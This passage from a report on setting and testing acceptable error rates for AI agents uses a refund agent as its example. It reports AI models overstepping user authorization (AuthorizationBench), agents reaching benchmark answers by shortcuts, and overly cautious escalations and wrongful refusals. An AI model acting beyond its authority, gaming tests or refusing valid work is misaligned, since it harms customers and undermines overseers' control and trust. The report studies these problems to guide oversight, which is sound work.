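| SIL 2 | Under 1 in 100 | Under 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | Under 1 in 1,000 | Under 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1 in 100 million |

"Rarely" means no more than once a year, according to Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors. The standard doesn't assign a level to each kind of equipment. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), one part of the standard, describes several methods for choosing a level, and the choice of method depends on the sector and the circumstances.

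Suppose a tank would reach a dangerous pressure once every ten years, and its operator will accept an explosion once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which requires safety integrity level (SIL) 3.

The limit therefore applies to the safeguard and depends on how often something else goes wrong. A deployer can set limits for the checks on an agent in a similar way. Employees who catch 80% of wrong refunds miss one in five, which is too many even for SIL 1. That miss rate may be acceptable for a $40 refund, but it would be poor for the last safeguard against anything dangerous.

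The SIL figures cover only random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. According to itemis, faults in the specification or the software are hard to assign meaningful probabilities, so the standard also sets requirements for how engineers develop the system at each SIL.

### The risk of death to one person

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) starts from the person at risk instead of the equipment. The HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, uses these guidelines for a person's annual risk of death:

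- Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, the risk is unacceptable for all but exceptional groups.
- Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable.
- In between, it is tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

The upper limits give a deployer the maximum that ALARP alone does not set. The limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, because the public bears such risks for society's benefit without having chosen them. This supports counting customers' losses when the retailer sets its limit for wrong refusals.

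HSE published its first guidelines of this kind after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 the inquiry's report recommended that HSE set out tolerable levels of risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could debate them. The figure of 1 in 1,000 roughly matched the risk that high-risk groups of workers already faced, according to the safety consultancy Risktec.

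The limits are therefore loose for most industries. The HSE notes that they "rarely bite", and gives the death rate in construction in 1999/2000 as 1 in 21,438. In 2025 the HSE said it was moving the framework to new web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

Operators of hazardous sites can be required to spend more on reducing a risk the higher it is. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE wrote for inspectors of major chemical sites and has since withdrawn, required operators to reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. For risks between broadly acceptable and intolerable, operators had to spend more for the same benefit as the risk approached the intolerable limit. The guidance mentioned a suggested maximum of ten times the benefit. On that scale, a check that saved the retailer $2,000 a month could justify spending $20,000 a month if the error rate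 were close to intolerable, but not much more than $2,000 if it were close to broadly acceptable.

### Food-assistance payments

The closest precedent for the refund agent is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Like the agent, states decide whether people are entitled to money, and how much, before it is paid out. The federal government pays for the benefits, but under a 2025 law, states with high error rates will have to pay part of the cost, in most cases from October 2027.

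The US Department of Agriculture, in a release by USDA (2026), gives a national error rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year. Congress set the threshold at 6%. States at or above it must also submit a plan for correcting the causes. According to the think tank Brookings, only nine states were below 6%. The law has three steps:

| State's payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays |
|---|---|
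| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The rate is based on dollar amounts and includes both underpayments and overpayments, as Grocery Dive notes. Together they came to $10.1 billion. The rate does not measure fraud, as USDA (2025) pointed out when it released the previous year's figures.

Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays 50 refunds and wrongly refuses 90 claims, all for $40. The SNAP method adds the two kinds of error, for a total of $5,600, or 1.4% of the $400,000 the agent decides on. Subtracting one from the other would give only 0.4%. An agent could even decide every claim wrongly and show an error rate of zero, if its wrong payments and wrong refusals came to the same amount.

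The SNAP penalties have two weaknesses that a deployer should avoid. The first is that they rise in large steps. A state that distributes $1 billion in benefits would owe nothing at an error rate of 5.9% and $50 million at 6%. APHSA, an association of state human services agencies, warns that the rates can fluctuate significantly, so a state near a step could owe millions by chance.

The second is an exception for the worst performers. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) reports that states with an error rate of at least 13.34% don't have to start paying until the 2029 fiscal year or later. A state at 13% would therefore have paid less in the short term with a slightly higher rate. Alaska, at over 23%, gets a delay, while a state at 11% may have to pay 15% of its benefits in 2028.

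### Bank models

US bank regulators set no acceptable error rate for the statistical models that banks use for tasks such as estimating which borrowers will default. From 2011, the main guidance on the risks of these models was a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced it.

Under the new guidance, each bank sets its own performance thresholds and considers adjusting or rebuilding a model whose results stay outside them. Experts with enough independence and standing to force changes should challenge the model throughout its life. The Federal Reserve also advises banks to assess the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions, since one fault could affect several.

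The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", but they still expect a bank's general risk management to cover such systems. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced plans to ask for information on how banks use such AI.

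A bank that wants to deploy an agent therefore has to choose its own acceptable error rate, much as the EU AI Act leaves the threshold to the provider. Letting banks choose makes sense for models whose uses vary widely, but two banks could then accept very different error rates for the same decision.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a state-supervised pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic makes individual decisions about renewing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) runs for 12 months. The pilot began with about 190 drugs, covers only renewals, and excludes controlled substances.

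*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes how Doctronic's AI system handles prescription renewals. The system confirms the patient's identity, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and asks about the patient's medical history. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors.

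Human review is supposed to decrease in three phases. According to Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before these go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. In the last phase, reviews are monthly. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company checks only 10% of cases.

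When the pilot began, Fortune (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. Deseret News (2026) describes the figure as agreement with physicians' treatment plans, and writing a treatment plan is a different task from renewing a prescription. Perrone reports that in the company's own study of 500 telehealth consultations, the system's diagnoses matched doctors' diagnoses 80% of the time.

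Results for actual renewals came out in May. Fierce Healthcare gives them as percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

- The system recommended renewing 720. The first physician agreed with about 655 of these (91%) and wanted more information on the other 65.
- A second physician looked at those 65 and approved about 43. That left 22 that neither physician approved, so the agreement rate rose to 97%.
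- The system escalated the remaining 280. Physicians considered about 87 of these escalations (31%) overly cautious.

On first review, physicians disagreed with the system in about 152 of 1,000 cases, or 15%. Most of these disagreements were about whether to ask for more information or to escalate, and needless escalation mainly wastes time. The 22 unapproved renewals are the closest figure to a count of dangerous errors.

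The 97% figure is somewhat inflated because the second physician saw only cases that the first had not approved, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though Utah has started an independent review. The two physicians often disagreed with each other, so agreeing with one of them does not mean being right.

Fierce Healthcare reported that seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, with physicians reviewing every renewal. According to an earlier update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident in about the first three months, and Doctronic rated the disputed cases from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to users who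 deliberately try to mislead it.

Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the program. The board's chair, speaking personally, told Perrone that patients' conditions often change within six months, and that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. Utah has since set up a working group with the board, and several drugs have come off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for continued physician oversight.

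In the phases that Healthesystems describes, Utah advances from one to the next based on the number of patients. That number determines how much evidence the state collects before reducing review, but not which result would be good enough. The retailer should decide on both the amount of evidence and the acceptable result before its own rollout. For example, it could let the agent pay refunds above $20 only after employees have reviewed 2,000 smaller ones and found no more than ten errors.

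### Whether AI should meet a stricter standard than people

In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) polled staff at a morning meeting of one Copenhagen hospital's radiology department. On average, respondents accepted an error rate of 11.3% from humans but only 6.8% from AI. People often cite these figures as the views of radiologists, but the respondents also included radiographers, secretaries and administrators. The questions covered only the diagnosis of knee osteoarthritis, a low-risk task.

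The hospital had just introduced an algorithm for this task, and the algorithm had misclassified the first patient, which may partly explain the answers. The answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points around the 6.8% average for AI. The researchers excluded one of the 45 respondents, who would have accepted 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, narrowing the gap from 4.5 points to 3.3.

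Comparison with actual performance matters more. Lenskjold and colleagues cite an earlier test in which human readers disagreed with experts on 10–14% of knee images and the algorithm had an error rate of 13%. Neither would have met the 6.8% standard. If radiologists got 12% of images wrong and an algorithm 9%, applying a 6.8% limit to the algorithm alone would keep it out of use, and 30 more patients in every 1,000 would get a wrong reading.

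Patients may care less about the distinction between human and AI decisions. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, people with an eye condition ranked different ways of making treatment decisions. The error rate and the presence of a second check mattered much more to them than whether a human or an AI decided. Whether the checker was human made almost no difference to them.

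A critic of the Utah pilot argued in Fortune that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale. The same is true of human errors, but an agent is more likely to repeat one mistake across many cases.

The HSE's framework offers a precedent for treating such errors separately. It recognizes that a risk can be low for each person and still be unacceptable in total, as after a railway disaster, and sets a separate limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people at once. The retailer could likewise hold the agent to the same average error rate as its employees, but halt it after 20 wrong refunds with the same cause. This would address repeated mistakes more directly than a lower average rate would.

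Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, asks only that AI meet standards akin to those for doctors. Showing that a system meets them requires evidence, and he objects that Utah didn't demand data on renewals before the launch. A policy director at the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI, told Perrone that resistance to AI comes mainly from doctors' economic fears, which may explain some of it.

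### What an agent's limits can borrow

These precedents show how to construct a limit. Aviation sets stricter limits for worse failures, every numerical limit has a unit, and SNAP imposes a financial penalty for exceeding its limit. The retailer also needs to name someone responsible for each limit, preferably whoever answers for the resulting losses. Its limits might look like this, with illustrative figures for refusals and emails.

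| Error | Monthly limit | Owner | If the agent exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund paid | 0.5% of all decisions | Finance director | Employees approve every refund above $20 |
| Valid claim refused | 1% of refusals | Head of customer service | Employees review every refusal |
| Wrong email template | 3% of emails | Head of customer service | Engineers correct the templates or instructions |
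| Customer's data sent to someone else | None acceptable | Chief executive | The agent halts until an investigation ends |

The limit for refusals is below the 1.7% break-even rate, which included the customer's loss. The consequences reduce the agent's authority where it has performed badly, and they don't become lighter if its record gets worse.

The very low failure rates from aviation and industry don't carry over to AI agents. They come from parts with known ways of failing, in conditions that engineers can specify. An agent's failure rate, unlike a relay's, can depend on how persuasively a customer words a request. A claim that an agent fails once in a billion decisions would therefore lack the basis that the rates for parts have. Even in aviation and industry, the numbers don't cover software design faults well. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex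 systems and relies on disciplined development to reduce errors in them.

SNAP's approach transfers better because it measures wrong payments whatever caused them. But a rate measured this way applies only to the cases and the system it was measured on. The algorithm in Copenhagen gave the same answer for the same image every time, whereas a language model's answers can change with small differences in wording, and a vendor may replace the model. The FAA expects at least an assessment of how any modification to an aircraft affects the existing safety analysis. A new model version changes the part of the agent that makes the decisions, so the retailer should measure the error rate again before the new version pays any refunds.

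## How to test whether an agent meets its error rate

Before the refund agent pays anything, the retailer has to check that at most 0.5% of its decisions result in a wrong refund. If employees review 100 of its proposed decisions and find no errors, that is weak evidence, because an agent that is wrong 3% of the time would also make no errors in 100 decisions about one time in 21.

### How many runs a claim needs

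Let p be the agent's true error rate and n the number of cases in the test. If the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 100 cases without an error, the bound is therefore about 3%. The 95% confidence level means that an agent with an error rate above the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The chance that this particular agent is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the retailer had reason to believe beforehand.

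If the agent makes one error in the test, the retailer has to add the probability of exactly one error, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left-hand side. The bound then rises to about 4.74/n, so the retailer needs nearly 60% more cases to support the same claim.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
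| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

The retailer has to choose the column before testing starts. If it planned 598 cases but carried on to 947 after finding one error, an agent with an error rate of exactly 0.5% would have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

At $2 a review, ruling out the break-even error rate of 5% costs $118, and ruling out 0.5% takes 598 cases and costs about $1,200. But these tests allow no errors, so they also reject good agents. An agent that is wrong 0.25% of the time, half the limit, would pass the 598-case test only 22% of the time. With 2,000 cases, the retailer can allow four errors, and this agent would pass 44% of the time. With 5,000 cases, which cost $10,000 to review, the retailer can allow 16 errors, and the agent would pass about 87% of the time.

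The example rule for widening the agent's authority allows up to ten errors in 2,000 cases. That is an observed error rate of 0.5%, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 0.85%. Conformal risk control allowed four errors in 999 cases for the same 0.5% limit because it guarantees that limit only on average. Someone who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is within 0.5% needs about 1,830 cases to allow four errors.

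For account deletion, the break-even rate is 0.1%, so the retailer would need 2,995 deletions without an error. At 100 deletions a month, that would take two and a half years, or nearly four if the agent made a single error. Test accounts would be quicker, but the dangerous cases are the unusual ones, such as a customer with an open order or two people sharing an email address, and somebody would have to think of them all. Checking 2,995 test deletions would also cost about $6,000, the same as having an employee review every real deletion for two and a half years. So deletion should stay with a human.

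### When 600 runs are worth fewer than 600 trials

These counts assume that every case is a fresh draw from the work the agent will actually do. Agent tests rarely meet that condition.

Running 60 cases ten times each produces 600 results, and if all are clean, the formula gives a bound of 0.5%. That bound may be too low, because repeated runs of the same case may mostly give the same result. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reports the results of OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the case completely determined the result, the retailer's 600 runs would provide only as much evidence as 60, and the bound would be 5%. Near-duplicate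 cases cause the same problem, since testing 600 claims about cracked kettles reveals little about how the agent handles claims about coats.

**Grader error.** A person or a program has to decide whether each result is right. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. Rabanser and colleagues report that a later check found faults, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, accuracy rose significantly across the agents.

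The lower the limit, the more a grader's mistakes matter. If the limit is 0.5%, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of correct decisions will report about twice as many false errors as the limit allows real ones. If it misses a fifth of the real errors, a test that allows no detected errors needs 748 cases instead of 598. Employees who judge 98% of cases correctly are wrong about 2%, which is four times the limit. A second person should therefore check every decision the grader flags and a random sample of those it passes, because otherwise nobody will notice the errors it misses.

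An agent can also score well by finding the answers instead of doing the task. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that an audit of its own test software found the correct answers in a folder the agent could open, and found agents going straight to websites that hosted the answers. Both routes were then blocked. METR searches its runs for such shortcuts by software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones. If the retailer replays old claims, it has to make sure the order record doesn't already show what an employee decided.

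**An unrepresentative environment.** Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability always depends on the environment in which it is used. Test cases therefore have to match real use statistically, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. The retailer would learn little about how its agent handles returned Christmas presents by testing it on claims from July. Simulated customers may also be clearer and more honest than real ones.

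**Updates.** A new model version voids a test result, and smaller changes can too. Even a new sentence in the agent's instructions may affect unrelated cases. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most methods of predicting reliability assume a bug fix works, but a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. The only way to regain confidence seems to be to run the new version for a long time without trouble.

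### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Two papers from 1993 describe the limits of testing the software in aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

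Butler and Finelli, the two NASA researchers, then consider ways around this. Engineers can fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement so far. For one experimental program, this method predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Separate teams can also write several versions of the program and take a majority vote of the outputs. This would greatly reduce failures if the versions failed independently, but Butler and Finelli find no good grounds for assuming that they do. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail too. The same reasoning applies when one language model checks another.

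Littlewood and Strigini also show that, for someone with no prior knowledge of the system, t₀ hours without a failure give a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) that the next t hours will be failure-free too. The chance of another failure-free run of the same length is therefore only 50%. Counting deletions instead of hours, 2,995 deletions without a failure would give a 97% chance that the next 100 would also be failure-free.

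A good track record in development adds only limited confidence in a new system. If a company's method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the next one has a 92% chance of success (11/12) by the same kind of reasoning. An assessor who believes in a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing must have more or less believed it before the testing began.

Butler and Finelli point out that 16 days of testing could show that a system meets their one-in-a-billion standard if it gets an input only once a month but engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. Agents are closer to this case than flight controls are. The refund agent gets a claim about every four minutes, and the retailer could run thousands of copies at once, so 3 million test runs are feasible. Deciding whether 3 million answers are right is harder, and Butler and Finelli warn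 that this step can take longer than the run itself. At $2 each, the reviews would cost $6 million.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests possible, but argue that the doubt then moves to the test software and to whatever judges the answers. They also argue that the lowest failure rate testing can support depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. They reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that testing can never support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000.

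Littlewood and Strigini support attaching probabilities to design faults, partly because a probability shows that confidence is limited. They disagree with some engineers who conclude that nobody should do this, and with others who conclude that regulators are right to certify software by how its makers developed it. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to demand a number, and a company that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

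According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4, its strictest level, but another part states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains a two-channel design that avoids part of the problem. One channel does the whole job and fails at a rate that testing can measure. The other is so simple that it may have no faults. Under the approach's assumptions, the chance that both fail is at most the first channel's failure rate times the probability that the second has a fault.

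Suppose the agent requests a refund above $100 in 1% of decisions, and engineers who have examined the code that caps refunds at $100 estimate a one in 1,000 chance that it is faulty. The chance of an over-limit payment is then at most one in 100,000 per decision. That is far lower than a test of 2,000 cases could show, but it still depends on the engineers' judgment about the cap.

### Repeating the same task

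An average error rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same cases every time or fails at random. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. The older pass@k requires only one success in k attempts, so it makes an agent look better the more often it tries.

The shop in τ-bench is a fair stand-in for the retailer. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, the shop has 1,000 orders, 15 tools and 115 tasks. The tasks cover returns, exchanges, cancellations, address changes and requests for information. A language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the shop's database with the state it should be in.

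The estimate of pass^k for a task is the share of all possible groups of k runs, drawn from the agent's runs of that task, that contain only successes. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. The overall score is the average of these estimates across tasks.

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task, independent of its other attempts, has a pass^8 of 43% (0.9⁸). An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^8 of 90%. Both succeed 90% of the time on average, but the second agent is much easier to deploy because the retailer can find out which claims it gets wrong and send those to an employee.

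In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that even the best agents, such as one using OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks. On the retail tasks, their pass^8, the chance of succeeding at the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are out of date, but the measure is still useful.

The retailer should compare its acceptable error rate with the agent's average error rate, not with pass^k, because each real claim normally goes through the agent once and the average determines the monthly loss. Repeated runs matter more for fairness, since two customers with the same cracked kettle should get the same answer, and for cases where people try again after a refusal. If the agent wrongly approves a bad claim 5% of the time, someone who submits it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting paid at least once.

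### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton made the broadest attempt so far to measure reliability separately from success, using twelve metrics that cover four dimensions of reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that have no known faults, and 165 tasks from GAIA, in which a general assistant must browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps.

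| Dimension | How the researchers measured it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task under the same conditions | Low to modest for all models, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better |
| Robustness | Injected faults with a probability of 20%, reworded instructions, changed data formats | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but some did much worse when the wording changed |
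| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence after each task, compared with the outcome | Confidence matches average success better than it used to, but often fails to pick out the tasks that went wrong |
| Safety | A language model judged which rules the agent broke and how badly | The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA.

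The weakness with reworded requests matters most to the retailer, because customers won't phrase their claims the way the engineers did. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a travel-booking agent that understands "Friday morning" but books the wrong date for "Friday AM".

The consistency score measures how closely repeated runs of a task agree, so an agent that always fails scores as high as one that always succeeds. For each task the score is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes in five runs score 1, as do five failures, and four successes in five score 0.36. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. On Princeton's tracker, the least accurate agent got 16.7% of tasks right and had an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than several agents that got more than 60% right.

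An agent that is always right is also always consistent, so a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway, but Rabanser and colleagues reply that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks. An agent that is right 99.5% of the time must score at least 0.98 for outcome consistency, so the retailer would learn little from the score once the agent meets its limit. The score is more useful before then, when the retailer is looking for claims on which the agent's results vary between runs.

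The retailer can't get its error rate from the study either. The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness with equal weights, and the researchers used only one harness for each set of tasks. The airline set has only 26 tasks, so an agent that never failed on any of them could still have an error rate of up to 11% on new ones.

### Newer models and higher success thresholds

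OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, two of the tracker's latest additions, were more accurate than their predecessors, but neither was more reliable on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8% accuracy and 0.61 consistency on one set of tasks, and 79.5% accuracy and 0.84 consistency on the other.

Both models are older than the current leaders, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two and four other models on tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. This shows that a top position on a capability index can't replace testing an agent on the deployer's own work. It doesn't mean the models would fail at refunds, because research tasks are much harder to specify.

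METR's time horizons are the best-known measure linking a model's success rate to the length of a task. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which the model should succeed 50% or 80% of the time. In February 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 hours and 30 minutes at 50%, but only about an hour at 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% figure more useful for deciding how much work an agent can do without review.

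These estimates are also imprecise. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the same model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

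METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. If two tasks in 100 had no valid solution, a perfect agent would score 98% and miss the threshold. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, but a deployer can't infer the current 99% horizon from its growth rate alone.

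Another reason for caution is that a straight line through METR's data misses how difficulty for an AI changes with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and finds that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

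Horizons measured on tidy tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. Estimates based on METR's test were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived those estimates from the models' scores on a general capability index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents did worse on messier ones.

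The retailer can use a time horizon to judge whether an agent is worth testing. A refund decision takes an employee a few minutes, which is well within the range of current models. But even an 80% success rate would mean 2,000 wrong decisions a month, and the retailer wants fewer than 50 wrong refunds.

### A test protocol for the refund agent

The retailer should write down which errors it will count, their limits, the number of cases and the pass marks before it sees any results. The limits come from the earlier work on losses and budgets. If the retailer keeps adjusting and retesting the agent, the agent may eventually pass by chance. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test and a 40% chance of passing at least one test in ten. Engineers should therefore use one set of cases to improve the agent, and the retailer should test it on another set that they never see.

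The test cases should be a random sample of real claims from a whole year, with the original decisions removed. Running the agent costs much less than reviewing its answers, so the retailer can run 10,000 claims with the payment and email tools disconnected and review only some of the decisions. A random sample of 2,000 decisions would include about 200 refusals, too few to test a 1% limit on wrong refusals. Reviewers can also check the other 800 or so refusals, bringing the total to 2,800 reviews at a cost of $5,600, plus the cost of second opinions.

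| Error | Limit | Decisions to review | Most errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund paid | 0.5% of all decisions | 2,000 chosen at random | 4 |
| Valid claim refused | 1% of refusals | 1,000 refusals | 4 |
| Wrong email template | 3% of emails | 400 chosen at random | 6 |
| Customer's data sent to someone else | None acceptable | All of the above | 0 |

The agent has to pass every row of the table. No test can establish that it passes the last row, because an agent could make 2,000 decisions without a disclosure and still average 15 disclosures a month in use. For that row, the retailer depends on the agent's permission limits, which need separate tests.

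Because the sample includes extra refusals, the retailer has to weight the errors before comparing their costs. Three wrong payments in the random 2,000 would mean about 15 a month, or $600. Three wrong refusals in 1,000 would mean about three a month, or $360 if each costs the retailer and the customer a combined $120.

Next, engineers should run about 200 of the claims five times each and look at those with mixed results. Each claim still counts only once towards the limits. The engineers should also have a few people reword the customers' messages.

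The retailer can reuse the 200 claims for fault injection, which means making tools fail on purpose to see how the agent responds. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20%, far more often than most real systems do, so the retailer should report these results separately from the error rate. The most important fault to simulate is a payment that goes through but whose confirmation is lost. An agent that tries again would pay twice unless the payment system refuses the duplicate.

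Finally, the retailer should decide in advance what will trigger a retest. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals even if the agent hasn't changed, because the systems and data around it change.

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model | The whole test, before the new version pays any refunds |
| Engineers change the instructions, the tools or the harness | The whole test, on new cases |
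| The refund procedure changes | The whole test, after reviewers have agreed on how to apply the new rules |
| The retailer adds a product range, country or language | A separate test on claims from that group |
| A new person or model does the grading | A second review of decisions already graded |
| Six months pass without any of these | A new random sample of 2,000 decisions |
| Reviews of live decisions show an error rate above a limit | The whole test, once engineers have fixed the cause |

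The retailer should ask its vendor for a fixed model version and notice of any change, so that it can respond to updates. Two full tests a year would cost about $11,200 in first reviews, a little over half the cost of reviewing every decision for one month.

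## Experiments on whether agents stay within their authority

The refund agent's test protocol measures how often its decisions are wrong, but not whether the agent would also do things nobody asked for or whether its permission limits would stop it. Researchers have measured both in simulated offices, shops and software projects.

### When only instructions hold an agent back

Zhang and colleagues released AuthorizationBench, the test behind the 19.2% figure, in October 2026. They started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user asked for, turned each into a task, and made 242 more tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Each of the 286 tasks can be finished without overstepping, and each comes with a list of results that count as finishing the job and a list of actions the user did not authorize.

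Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in each of three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. A fifth model judged the runs. A human checked 100 of them and agreed with the model's verdict on authorization in 97.

Every configuration Zhang and colleagues tested sometimes overstepped its authority. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness.

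| Comparison | Share of runs out of authorization |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Unauthorized action does direct harm, or does none | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Malicious injection or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. A retailer therefore can't expect to fix overstepping by paying for more reasoning, or assume that an agent will avoid an action because it is harmful.

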